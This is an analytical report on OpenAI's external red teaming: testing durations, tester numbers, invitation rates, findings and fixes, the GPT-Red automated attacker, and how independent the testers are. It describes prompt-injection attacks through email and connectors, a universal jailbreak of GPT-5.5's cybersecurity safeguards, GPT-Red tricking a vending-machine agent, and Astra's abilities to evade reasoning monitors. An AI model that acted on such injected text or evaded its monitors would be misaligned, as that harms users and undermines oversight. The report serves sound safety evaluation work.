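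The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply reduced its testing time. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, which cites the newspaper's report, describes the reduction as "from months to days" for some models, but also as from weeks to days. A developer that cut testing from months to days has probably abandoned a whole way of testing, whereas one that cut it from weeks to days may have run the same tests in less time.

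The times that OpenAI published for GPT-5 four months later were mostly between one and three weeks.

| Launch | Testers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About seven months from the start of recruitment to release |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | External red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | 80 hours over one week |
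| GPT-5, August 2025 | 19 biologists using the API | 10 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Two groups working on prompt injection | Two weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft's AI Red Team | "Several weeks" |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, ending two weeks before launch |

The times for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover a whole programme, while those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cover single campaigns or organisations, which may have run one after another. The figures therefore don't prove that testing became ten times shorter. A short campaign can also involve a lot of work, as when the 19 biologists put in about 380 hours (20 each) over 10 days. Testers who already know the system, or have automated tools, also need less time to get started.

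Still, each group could test only during its own campaign, and some had very recent versions of the model. SecureBio's results for GPT-5 include a helpful-only version labelled 26 July. If the label gives the date of the checkpoint, SecureBio had at most 12 days to test it, interpret the results and report them before OpenAI published the system card for the launch.

SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before launch, which left OpenAI some time to respond. But the checkpoints SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations after the launch. The UK AI Security Institute broke the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI then changed them. The institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

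Limited time restricts what testers can learn, and the clearest evidence of this comes from GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The UK institute examined whether people could still monitor the model by reading its reasoning. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid such monitoring. But the institute did not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, so it could not tell how well Astra would evade monitors in practice. The institute said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI published that warning on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model.

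## How many people take part, and how often are they called?

More than 400 people outside OpenAI helped test GPT-5, but the company has not published how many people belong to its Red Teaming Network. The 400 figure is a launch total, meaning everyone outside the company who helped test a particular model, including people who work for outside organisations or come through a vendor. It is easily confused with the size of the standing pool or of a cohort, which is a group that takes part in only one campaign.

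The number of testers reported for a launch can exceed the size of the developer's network, because many testers may not be members. It can also be smaller than the sum of the cohorts, because the same person may join several campaigns. Of the 400 testers reported for GPT-5, 25 were in the attack-planning cohort and 19 were in the cohort that attacked the API. These two cohorts make up at most 11% of the total, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 400 belonged to its network.

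### The published totals

OpenAI reported increasingly large numbers of outside red teamers for its launches until GPT-5. Its system cards for three major 2026 releases describe the outside red teaming but don't include a headcount.

| Launch | Reported total | Whom or what OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | 23 | Outside researchers |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than 50 | Outside experts |
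| GPT-4o, May 2024 | More than 100 | External red teamers with 45 languages and backgrounds in 29 countries |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | More than 400 | External testers and experts, who worked more than 5,000 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No headcount for the expert campaigns | Campaigns on biology and cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | No headcount for the jailbreak testing | Four private organisations, working for more than a month |
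| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No headcount for the jailbreak testing | Four private organisations |

The increase from 100 to 400 probably overstates how much red teaming grew, because OpenAI counted "external red teamers" for GPT-4o but "external testers and experts" for GPT-5. The second group could include people who only advised on a test or graded answers.

It is also unclear which outside organisations the GPT-5 total includes. According to OpenAI, users of an online arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, made 28,367 attempts to get answers about biological weapons. OpenAI did not publish how many people made these attempts. If the total of 400 includes everyone who tried the arena, many of them may have spent only an evening on the task.

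More than 70 of Microsoft's security and safety experts tested GPT-5 by hand over several weeks, and Microsoft's AI Red Team also ran nearly a million automated conversations. Seventy people working full time for just three weeks would have put in 8,400 hours, well above the 5,000 that OpenAI reported for all testers. So either most of the Microsoft experts worked on GPT-5 part time, or OpenAI left them out of its total.

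The GPT-4o cohort had a hundred people from 29 countries, an average of between three and four per country. If a third of them came from the United States, the other 28 countries averaged fewer than three each. A single Swahili speaker can notice a problem that nobody else in the cohort would. But if she misses it, there may be nobody else to catch it, and if she thinks an answer is offensive, OpenAI can't easily check whether other speakers agree.

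### People who are not red teamers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card mentions nearly 200 early-access partners. This is not the total number of red-teamers for the launch. Early users can find faults, but a firm using a new model to write software has no particular reason to spend a week looking for a way around the biological safeguards.

Including the partners would also misleadingly suggest that GPT-5.5 had about half as many testers as GPT-5, when the real number of red teamers could have been 30 or 500.

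### From headcounts to computing time

For its 2026 models, OpenAI has published more about the scale of its automated testing than about the number of human testers. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, a figure it converted to hours on one standard AI chip, the A100. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do that much computing.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated red teaming. That figure includes only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models attacking it. OpenAI also said its newer attacking models needed less computing to do the same job, so the figure doesn't mean that it tested Astra less.

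GPU-hours can't be converted into hours of human work either. An automated attacker can try thousands of variations on a trick overnight, which no person could do, but it searches for the kind of failure its designers specified. A doctor may need only ten minutes and almost no GPU time to notice that a model gives plausible but outdated advice about a drug.

The missing headcounts have a reasonable explanation. In 2026 OpenAI gave much of its jailbreak testing to organisations that combine human experts with their own automated tools. If one engineer runs a program that makes 50,000 attempts, "one tester" doesn't describe the work well. OpenAI could still publish the number of people and their hours, as it did in 2025, alongside the computing time. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether human testing grew, shrank or stayed the same as automated testing expanded.

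### How much does each person do?

GPT-5's 400 testers averaged about 12.5 hours each, based on a total of 5,000 hours. OpenAI gave both figures as minimums, so the true average could be higher or lower.

The average also doesn't show how much a typical tester worked. If 40 of the 400 testers worked 80 hours each and the other 360 worked five hours each, the total would be 5,000 hours and the average 12.5, but nobody would have worked close to 12.5 hours. The 40 would have done 3,200 of the 5,000 hours, or nearly two-thirds of the work.

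That example is hypothetical, but the real effort was certainly somewhat uneven. The 19 biologists who tested the API averaged 20 hours each. Participation can vary widely when testers decide for themselves how much to do. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, for example, fewer than half of the people admitted were active.

OpenAI has published hours for only a small part of the GPT-5 work. The biologists' 380 hours and FAR.AI's 80 hours come to 460, or about 9% of the 5,000-hour total, if that total includes FAR.AI's work. The remaining hours could be spread fairly evenly over hundreds of people or concentrated in a few long campaigns.

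How the hours are divided among testers matters because some problems take a long time to find. In one round of Anthropic's bounty, successful testers needed an average of 27 hours for each universal jailbreak. A group of 400 people working 12.5 hours each would mostly stop before finding one, whereas 40 people working 125 hours each would have time to. The larger group would be much better for finding mistakes in many languages and professions. Both groups work 5,000 hours in total, so a useful report would also include the median hours per person and the number of people who worked more than, say, 40 hours.

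### What network members agreed to

OpenAI told applicants to its network that they might work as few as 5 to 10 hours in a year, and that it would agree on the hours with each member individually. It also told them not to expect to test every new model.

GPT-5's testers averaged 12.5 hours on that launch alone, which is more than the network's annual minimum of 5 to 10 hours. If every member gave only the minimum, OpenAI would need between 500 and 1,000 members to supply 5,000 hours, and none would have time left for its other launches that year. This suggests that many of the people who tested GPT-5 were not in the network or that some members worked far more than the minimum, and probably both.

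OpenAI also releases models much more often than it did when it designed the network. It released at least eight numbered versions from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A member who wanted to test all of them would need an employer that allowed time for it. A low minimum makes sense for OpenAI because it lets people with demanding jobs join, and they often have the expertise OpenAI needs.

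### The expected number of invitations

The average number of invitations a member gets in a year depends on three things: the number of campaigns (C), the average number of pool members in each cohort (n), and the number of people in the pool (N). If everyone who is invited accepts, the formula is:

invitations per member per year = C × n / N

A hypothetical developer that runs 12 campaigns a year and picks 20 pool members for each has 240 places to fill. The table shows what this would mean for pools of three sizes. The last column assumes the developer picks each cohort at random.

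| Hypothetical pool | Average invitations per member per year | Members with no invitation all year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 2.4 | 7% |
| 300 people | 0.8 | 44% |
| 1,000 people | 0.24 | 78% |

With 300 members, each would receive slightly less than one invitation a year on average, and almost half would receive none in a given year. With 1,000, a typical member would wait about four years for an invitation. By then, they might have changed jobs, lost interest or forgotten they had joined.

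In practice the developer picks people for their expertise, so many members' chances differ widely from the pool's average of 0.8 invitations a year. If the pool of 300 includes 12 virologists, and three biology campaigns a year each need six of them, the hypothetical virologist in Brazil can expect 1.5 invitations a year. If the pool also includes 20 anthropologists, and only one campaign a year needs two of them, each anthropologist can expect one invitation every ten years.

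Refusals also affect how often people are invited. If half the people invited are too busy, the developer has to send 40 invitations to fill 20 places. Members of the 300-person pool would then get an average of 1.6 invitations a year but still take part in only 0.8 campaigns. A developer that needs testers at short notice may learn who usually says yes and invite them first, which would concentrate the work among fewer people.

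One tester's record shows that some people are called often. Torin van den Bulk of ControlPlane worked on four models and products, all of which OpenAI tested and released within about a year. If projects were assigned at random in the hypothetical 300-person pool, only about two members would get four or more in a year. He may have been very lucky, or the real pool may be smaller or the campaigns more numerous than in the example. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had a particular use for his security skills. But the public is also most likely to hear about members like him, because someone who joined in 2023 and was never called would have no work to publish a case study about.

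The private organisations that test OpenAI's safeguards seem to be called more regularly. According to OpenAI, four of them got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026. Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI did not name the organisations in either model's card when describing this work, but if they were the same four, each had at least two assignments that summer.

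### Why outsiders can't work out the real rate

OpenAI has published none of the three numbers needed to apply the formula to its network. Cohort sizes are available for a few campaigns, but those cohorts may include people from outside the network. The number of campaigns per year is also unknown, and counting launches would not reveal it because a single launch can have several.

The most serious gap is the size of the pool. Even if OpenAI published a complete list of campaigns and the number of network members in each, and these added up to the 240 places in the example, readers still couldn't work out how often members are called. The average would be 2.4 invitations a year in a network of 100 members but 0.24 in a network of 1,000, where most members would not be invited at all in a given year.

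The network's size can't be reliably estimated by dividing the 5,000 hours by the 5 to 10 hours OpenAI asked of each member, which gives the figures of 500 to 1,000 above. The 5 to 10 hours was the least a member might do, not the average, and the 5,000 hours includes work by people who never joined.

It is also hard to infer the network's size from the launch totals. More than 100 people tested GPT-4o, but the network could have had 50 members, with the other testers recruited elsewhere, or 2,000 members, most of whom OpenAI didn't ask to test the model.

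### A pool with a published size

OpenAI has disclosed more about another group of outside experts, its Global Physician Network. In October 2025 it described the network as a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries.

These clinicians mostly judge OpenAI models' answers to health questions and advise the company on how the models should respond, so the group is not a red-teaming network. It is still a useful comparison because OpenAI draws on the same standing pool for one project after another.

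Because the size of OpenAI's physician network is public, outsiders can estimate how much of it OpenAI uses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and OpenAI said they came from this network. More than half of the network therefore took part in a single project, or about 0.57 invitations per member. Outsiders can't make a similar estimate for the Red Teaming Network.

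The clinicians also seem to do a lot of work. In January 2026, Becker's reported in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* that 260 physicians had helped develop ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's that many of them had also worked on HealthBench, the company's test of how well models handle realistic health conversations. By April, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI's physician advisers had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses. If 300 people had shared these equally, each would have reviewed about 2,300, which would take nearly 80 hours at two minutes per response.

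As with GPT-5, the average is only a rough guide. Some advisers may have joined or left partway through, some may not belong to the network, and a few could have done most of the reviewing. Even so, the average suggests a much larger time commitment than the 5 to 10 hours a year that OpenAI mentioned to prospective red teamers.

OpenAI has also named many of these physicians in its May 2025 report on HealthBench, which allowed Becker's to identify the hospitals and universities where some of them work. Red teamers may reasonably want to keep their names private, because someone who knows how to get a model to explain a biological weapon could attract attention from criminals or hostile governments. But publishing the size of the Red Teaming Network, whether it is 150 people or 1,500, would not expose any members or help anyone attack a model.

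## What have outside testers found, and what did developers change?

Outside testers have found faults in OpenAI's models before release, ranging from a voice assistant that imitated its user to a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in a test set. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI responded with new safeguards, new automated tests or both. It has published much less about how well its fixes worked, and very little that would show whether a standing pool of testers finds more than people recruited for a single launch.

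### A model that copied its user's voice

GPT-4o can hold a spoken conversation, and it should always answer in a preset voice. During red teaming, it sometimes imitated the tester's voice in its answers without being asked.

Ahmad and colleagues relate the model's copying of voices to fraud and impersonation, since a criminal could use it to pose as someone else. It was also a malfunction, because users expect the assistant to keep the same voice. OpenAI used data from the testing to develop safeguards and an automated test that detects when the model departs from the preset voice.

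This finding was unusually easy to turn into a test because OpenAI already knew what the model should have done. Testers could find the fault just by talking to the model and listening. Anyone who checked only a transcript would have missed it, because the words themselves could be acceptable.

### How a finding becomes an automated test

Most findings take more work to convert. When testers explored DALL-E 3 without a fixed list of tasks, they exposed gaps in how it handled misleading images and self-harm, and found jailbreaks that produced sexual images. OpenAI built automated tests for some of these areas. Ahmad and colleagues describe what happens after staff have checked the examples against company policy:

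1. The testers' prompts serve as seeds, from which GPT-4 writes many similar ones.
2. A classifier marks the model's responses. For DALL-E 3, a language model wrote the final request to the image generator, so the classifier checked whether that language model refused a forbidden request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable.
3. OpenAI reruns the test on later versions.

Suppose a tester gets DALL-E 3 to make a realistic picture of a flood at a polling station that never flooded. GPT-4 could write 500 variations of the prompt with other disasters and cities, and OpenAI could run them all on the next version without bringing the tester back. One reason Ahmad and colleagues give for doing this is that human red teaming takes a lot of time and money. Reusing the prompts also frees testers to look for new problems.

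The automated test is only as reliable as its scoring, though. The DALL·E 3 classifier judged text before the model generated an image, so it could easily miss the innocuous words that testers had used to get past an earlier DALL·E's filter.

Classifiers can also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations. A company that relied on the score alone might have trained the model to refuse them.

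Some findings lead to more testing instead of a fix. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could convert text to and from Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits that people can't easily read. OpenAI then built tests to check whether the model could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it.

### Hidden instructions in GPT-5's connected tools

With a prompt injection, a stranger can attack a user without logging in to their account. If ChatGPT has access to the user's email, the stranger could send an email telling the model to pass on private files.

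Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking GPT-5's connectors. They tested the whole system, including the safeguards around the model. OpenAI identified ten notable issues from their 47 reports. It changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before release, and planned more work on other risks the groups had found.

The other 37 reports weren't necessarily wrong, since several reports may have described the same issue and others may have been correct but minor. OpenAI didn't say how many of the ten issues it had fixed by launch day.

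If the two groups worked separately, OpenAI could have estimated how many issues both had missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose one group found seven issues and the other found six, and three were the same, making ten distinct issues. The second group found three of the first group's seven, or 43%. If it also found 43% of all the issues, there are 14 in all, and both groups missed four.

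But if the groups found six and five issues with only one in common, they have also found ten distinct issues, and the same calculation gives a total of 30. Both estimates are probably too low, because both groups are likely to find the easiest issues first. The overlap would still be worth publishing.

Outside testers sometimes find problems the company already knows about. Microsoft's AI Red Team concluded that GPT-5's reasoning model needed to better recognise and respond to some cases of mental or emotional distress. OpenAI had seen similar results in its own tests of earlier models. It updated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress later in 2025, but it would probably have done so without Microsoft's report.

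### A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours

In the best-documented case from 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. According to OpenAI, expert red-teamers needed six hours to develop it.

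OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error in the institute's copy prevented the institute from checking them. There is therefore no outside evidence that the changed safeguards would have withstood six more hours of testing.

OpenAI's final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified in its other expert campaigns, for both biology and cybersecurity. This is useful evidence, but it shows only that the safeguards stopped attacks OpenAI already knew about, and a determined attacker would look for a new one.

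The biology campaign also showed why OpenAI uses several layers of protection. With sustained effort, experts got the model to give forbidden help, but a separate classifier detected the most important of these jailbreaks.

### Is a standing pool better than fresh recruitment?

These cases are good evidence that outside testers find faults worth fixing, but OpenAI rarely reports which testers came from its network, so they are poor evidence that a standing pool helps.

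Some of the findings almost certainly didn't come from network members. OpenAI released GPT-4 before the network existed, and DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023, while the network was still taking applications. The testers who found GPT-4's ability to encode text and the gaps in DALL-E 3 were therefore recruited for a single launch. The UK institute is a government body, and OpenAI didn't connect the two prompt-injection groups with the network. A member may have noticed GPT-4o's voice imitation, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

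The UK institute's work with OpenAI is an example of a lasting relationship. The institute began red teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI described the collaboration as ongoing and not tied to one launch. The institute therefore knew the company's systems fairly well when it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in 2026. That experience may have helped, but a skilled newcomer might also have broken them in six hours.

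The results for GPT-6 Astra also leave it unclear whether experience helps. The four private organisations that OpenAI valued for their long experience found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This could mean either that the model was very robust or that the testers' methods had become too familiar. OpenAI reported no comparison with newcomers that would help distinguish the two.

OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks in Astra. But the search had access to the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which the company doesn't expose through its external interfaces. OpenAI may also have fixed these weaknesses before the outside organisations could find them.

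### An experiment that would settle it

A pool member can differ from a newcomer in two ways: the developer has already vetted them, and they may have tested its earlier models. A fair experiment would separate these effects by comparing three groups:

- veterans, who belong to the pool and have tested before
- uncalled members, who belong to the pool but have never tested
- newcomers, whom the developer recruits for this launch using the same criteria

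Comparing veterans with uncalled members would measure the value of experience only if the developer had chosen at random whom to call. Otherwise, the veterans might do better because the developer had called its most promising members. Comparing uncalled members with newcomers would show whether membership itself helps.

Everyone would get the same checkpoint, instructions, pay and number of hours. The groups would have to work separately, unlike the biologists who shared their discoveries while testing GPT-5's API. Judges would count the serious faults without knowing which group had sent each report.

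Developers should count both the faults testers find per hour and the faults they report in time for launch, since new testers could find as many per hour as experienced ones and still report them too late.

The experiment would need quite a lot of people. Suppose testers in one group find an average of a serious faults each, and testers in another find b. If findings occur independently, the number of testers needed in each group is roughly:

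n = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

If newcomers averaged 0.5 faults each and veterans 0.75, a study would need about 157 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If veterans averaged 1.0, it would need only 47 in each group.

GPT-4o had just over 100 outside testers, which is enough to detect only a large advantage. The number of testers needed in practice would also be higher, since a few very good testers may find most of the faults. A developer could solve this by combining results from several launches.

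### Findings and tests both get old

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that red teaming captures risks at a particular moment. Later updates to a model may remove a fault or make it more serious. For instance, a jailbreak that once produced poor hacking advice is much more dangerous if the model can now build a working attack.

OpenAI addresses part of this problem by keeping old attacks and trying them again. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds protection and retests. Before releasing Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still covered them. It found no material regressions, and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits in its benchmark tests.

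Tests also become less informative as models improve. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its main jailbreak test with a harder one, based on red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker adapts over several turns. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired its old prompt-injection test for connectors because recent models scored too high for the results to be informative. Automated tests save testers from repeating old work, but someone eventually has to supply harder attacks.

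The other limit is that people need more and more knowledge to judge a model's answers, as SecureBio found with Astra. A helpful-only version of the model produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on one of its biosecurity tasks. SecureBio's experts then identified possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and it remained uncertain whether the answer would work in practice.

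This makes general expertise less useful than it was in 2023. The hypothetical virologist in Brazil could easily have spotted a textbook error in an early model's answer. To judge an answer about a specialised technique, she might need to have used that technique herself, or even to try it in a laboratory. So as models improve, a pool needs more specialists in narrow fields, and each will be relevant to fewer tests.

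### What automated attackers have changed

In November 2024, automated attackers could produce attacks in bulk, but OpenAI said they often repeated known tactics or invented new ones that didn't work. Its researchers were trying to fix this by rewarding an attacking model for trying something different as well as for succeeding.

Over the next two years, the company gave these attackers a much larger role. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training one by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and using it to find and patch weaknesses in the Atlas browser's agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker, which the company had trained on a scale comparable to some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

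GPT-Red trains against a group of defending models that learn at the same time. It earns a reward when it causes a failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find better attacks.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human red-teamers, using prompt-injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

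This is a big difference, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red's individual attacks were better, because OpenAI didn't report how many attempts each side made. Suppose every attempt by either side had a 1% chance of success. An attacker that made 14 attempts per scenario would succeed in about 13% of scenarios, and one that made 182 would succeed in about 84%. An attacker that can cheaply make 182 attempts is still very useful to a company trying to find weaknesses.

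After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

Automated attackers can also discover kinds of attack that people haven't taught them. An early version of GPT-Red found one that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitates the model's own reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached at least 95% against GPT-5.1, but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. That kind of training requires far more attacks than people can write.

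A model risks becoming especially good at resisting the attacker it trained against, and OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that this may be happening. On OpenAI's own GPT-Red test of prompt injections hidden in outside content, the failure rate fell from 3.77%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On attacks collected by Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, only about a threefold improvement.

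The two measures aren't directly comparable. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's figures would mean a fall from about 44% to 3% over 15 attempts, still a 14-fold improvement. The tests may also differ in difficulty and the tasks they cover. Even so, the smaller gain on Gray Swan's attacks is a good reason to keep collecting attacks from outside the company.

Public competitions are one way to do that. CAISI worked with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI developers on a paper about a large contest in which people attacked AI agents. NIST, the US standards agency, considers such contests a unique way to learn how secure AI systems are under attack. The attacks can then become an automated benchmark, as Gray Swan's did.

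Automated attackers now do much of the repetitive work of red teaming, which also means people read less disturbing material. But OpenAI still had to specify what the attacker could control and what result would earn a reward in each of GPT-Red's scenarios. An attacker trained to steal data, for example, would have earned no reward for reporting that GPT-4o was speaking in its user's voice.

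## How independent is testing by people the developer selects?

A developer with its own pool of testers chooses and pays them, decides what they test and what access they get, can choose not to invite them back, and can restrict what they publish. The objection to this arrangement is that if the testers report no serious problems, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

A jailbreak works no matter who chose or paid the person who found it, so the objection to developer-selected testers applies mainly when no problems are reported. In that case, the model may be safe, the testers may have missed a problem, or they may have found one that was never made public.

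A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let p be the chance that testers find a serious fault if the model has one, and q the chance that the public then learns of it. Assume that testers never raise false alarms, and that a member of the public starts out thinking a serious fault is as likely as not. After hearing nothing, they should put the probability of a fault at:

P(fault | silence) = (1 − pq) / (2 − pq)

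The same testing can reassure a company much more than the public, because the company hears about every finding. If there is a 50% chance that the fault exists, and testers would find it 80% of the time, hearing of no such finding lowers the probability to 17% for the company. For the public, hearing nothing lowers it to 22% if they would hear about 90% of such findings, but only to 44% if they would hear about a quarter of them.

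### Choosing and paying the testers

A company could fill its pool with testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has done this, although its rule against conflicts of interest is undefined and could allow it. The more likely problem is that a company will, in good faith, recruit for the dangers it already knows about. Then p may be high for those dangers and close to zero for the rest, however frank the testers are.

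OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results, which rules out a bonus for a favorable report.

But the promise doesn't cover the next contract. A hypothetical firm might earn $200,000 per launch and expect three launches next year. If it thinks a harsh public report would cut its chance of keeping the work from 90% to 70%, publishing it would lower the firm's expected revenue by $120,000, even though OpenAI pays the current bill in full.

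Financial dependence is a weaker concern for most individual members of OpenAI's network. Someone who works 10 hours a year for OpenAI and has a university job can afford to lose the fee. She may care more about keeping early access to new models, which could help her research.

Paying for results can even make testers more demanding, since a bounty tester who goes easy on the model earns nothing.

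Developers can stop using an evaluator, and without a formal arrangement they need no reason to do so. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023. In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access since. He didn't suggest that the companies were punishing METR, and METR described the earlier work as informal pilots.

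Criticism doesn't always end a tester's relationship with the developer. METR pointed out in its work on GPT-5 that testing just before release comes too late for some dangers, and OpenAI chose METR again in November 2026 for a more intrusive assessment.

### What the testers get to test

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that developers rarely let outside specialists test for dangerous capabilities before release, and gave them too little access when they did. He argued that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will. If evaluators still can't get anything dangerous out of the model, ordinary users probably can't either. Evaluators need even deeper access to judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, because a thief could retrain the model.

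Stein-Perlman corrected one point in the post after Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind pointed out that it left out the external testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. He acknowledged in the corrected version that Google had shared both that model and Gemini 1.0 Ultra with outside groups before deployment. He still objected that the groups got only versions with safety training and were not allowed to train them further.

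Much of his factual complaint is now out of date. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and UK government institutes. Outside assessors have since tested helpful-only versions of several OpenAI models.

His distinction between external red teaming and external evaluation still matters for a standing pool, because a company that has called on 100 pool members for a day or two each has not had the equivalent of an external evaluation. He described red teaming as several experts each spending about 10 hours trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and evaluation as a specialist team running tests that took perhaps 10,000 hours to develop. The first figure is time with the model and the second is time spent building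 tests, so they aren't directly comparable. His estimate of 10 hours was close to the average for GPT-5's outside testers, which was about 12.5.

One counterargument is that independent testers may be less competent than the developer. A commenter on the post recalled an employee of one of the companies saying that external evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at eliciting its models' capabilities. This claim is second-hand and convenient for the companies, but it is plausible, since employees work with the models every day. A tester who isn't very good at eliciting dangerous behaviour is unlikely to find it, however independent they are.

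In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed research and industry cases and found that exercises called red teaming varied in their purpose (which was often vague), the version of the system tested, the people and resources involved, and how companies used the results. They concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them.

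They also accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, so their criticism is compatible with everything OpenAI's testers have found. It applies to companies' public claims based on exercises that the public can't examine.

By that standard, OpenAI's original claim for its network was modest. In 2023, the company called it a complement to outside governance practices such as third-party audits. Ahmad and colleagues claimed more in their white paper, which listed independent assessment among the purposes of external red teaming.

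### What testers may publish

One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 requires assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish research. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer. Other clauses may do so. Under the published wording alone, OpenAI could refuse because a finding was embarrassing, or delay its answer until after launch.

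The definition of confidential information is also broad. It includes everything an assessor discovers by using a "non-public model", which means any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date. If an assessor gets a dangerous answer from a helpful-only model, the answer stays confidential even after OpenAI launches the ordinary version, because the helpful-only version is still unreleased. The same applies to a fault in an early checkpoint, so findings that depend on deeper access are harder to publish.

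Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor can't freely explain what it is forbidden to explain.

A third excerpt is more permissive. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research if OpenAI has approved it or if the results come from a publicly available version. An assessor could publish non-commercial research on the public version without asking, but other terms require approval for any publication. The excerpts also name the parties differently, so they probably come from different agreements, and outsiders can't tell which assessors signed which terms.

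OpenAI does approve critical work. METR and Irregular (the new name of Pattern Labs) published reports on GPT-5 after OpenAI's review, and Apollo published one on o1. These cases show that q is well above zero, but not how high it is, because a report that OpenAI refused to approve would not appear on any list.

None of these excerpts is known to apply to individual members of the Red Teaming Network. Their project work may stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI has not published the members' nondisclosure agreements, so it isn't clear whether a member can ever ask to publish a finding from a project.

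OpenAI's promise about payment was also addressed to third-party assessors, who include its expert panels but not its red teamers. The promise might therefore cover the hypothetical virologist in Brazil when OpenAI asks her to rate a model's answers, but not when it asks her to attack the safeguards.

### Assessors and government institutes

A third-party assessor is more independent than a pool member because it picks its own staff and methods and has a reputation to protect. It still depends on the developer for access, and often for money.

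Assessors can reduce that dependence by working with several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and the public report, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose.

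METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model, which removes the pressure of a launch date. Companies may also find it awkward to drop out after a harsh report, since readers would notice their absence. The companies could still keep important evidence out of the public version of the report.

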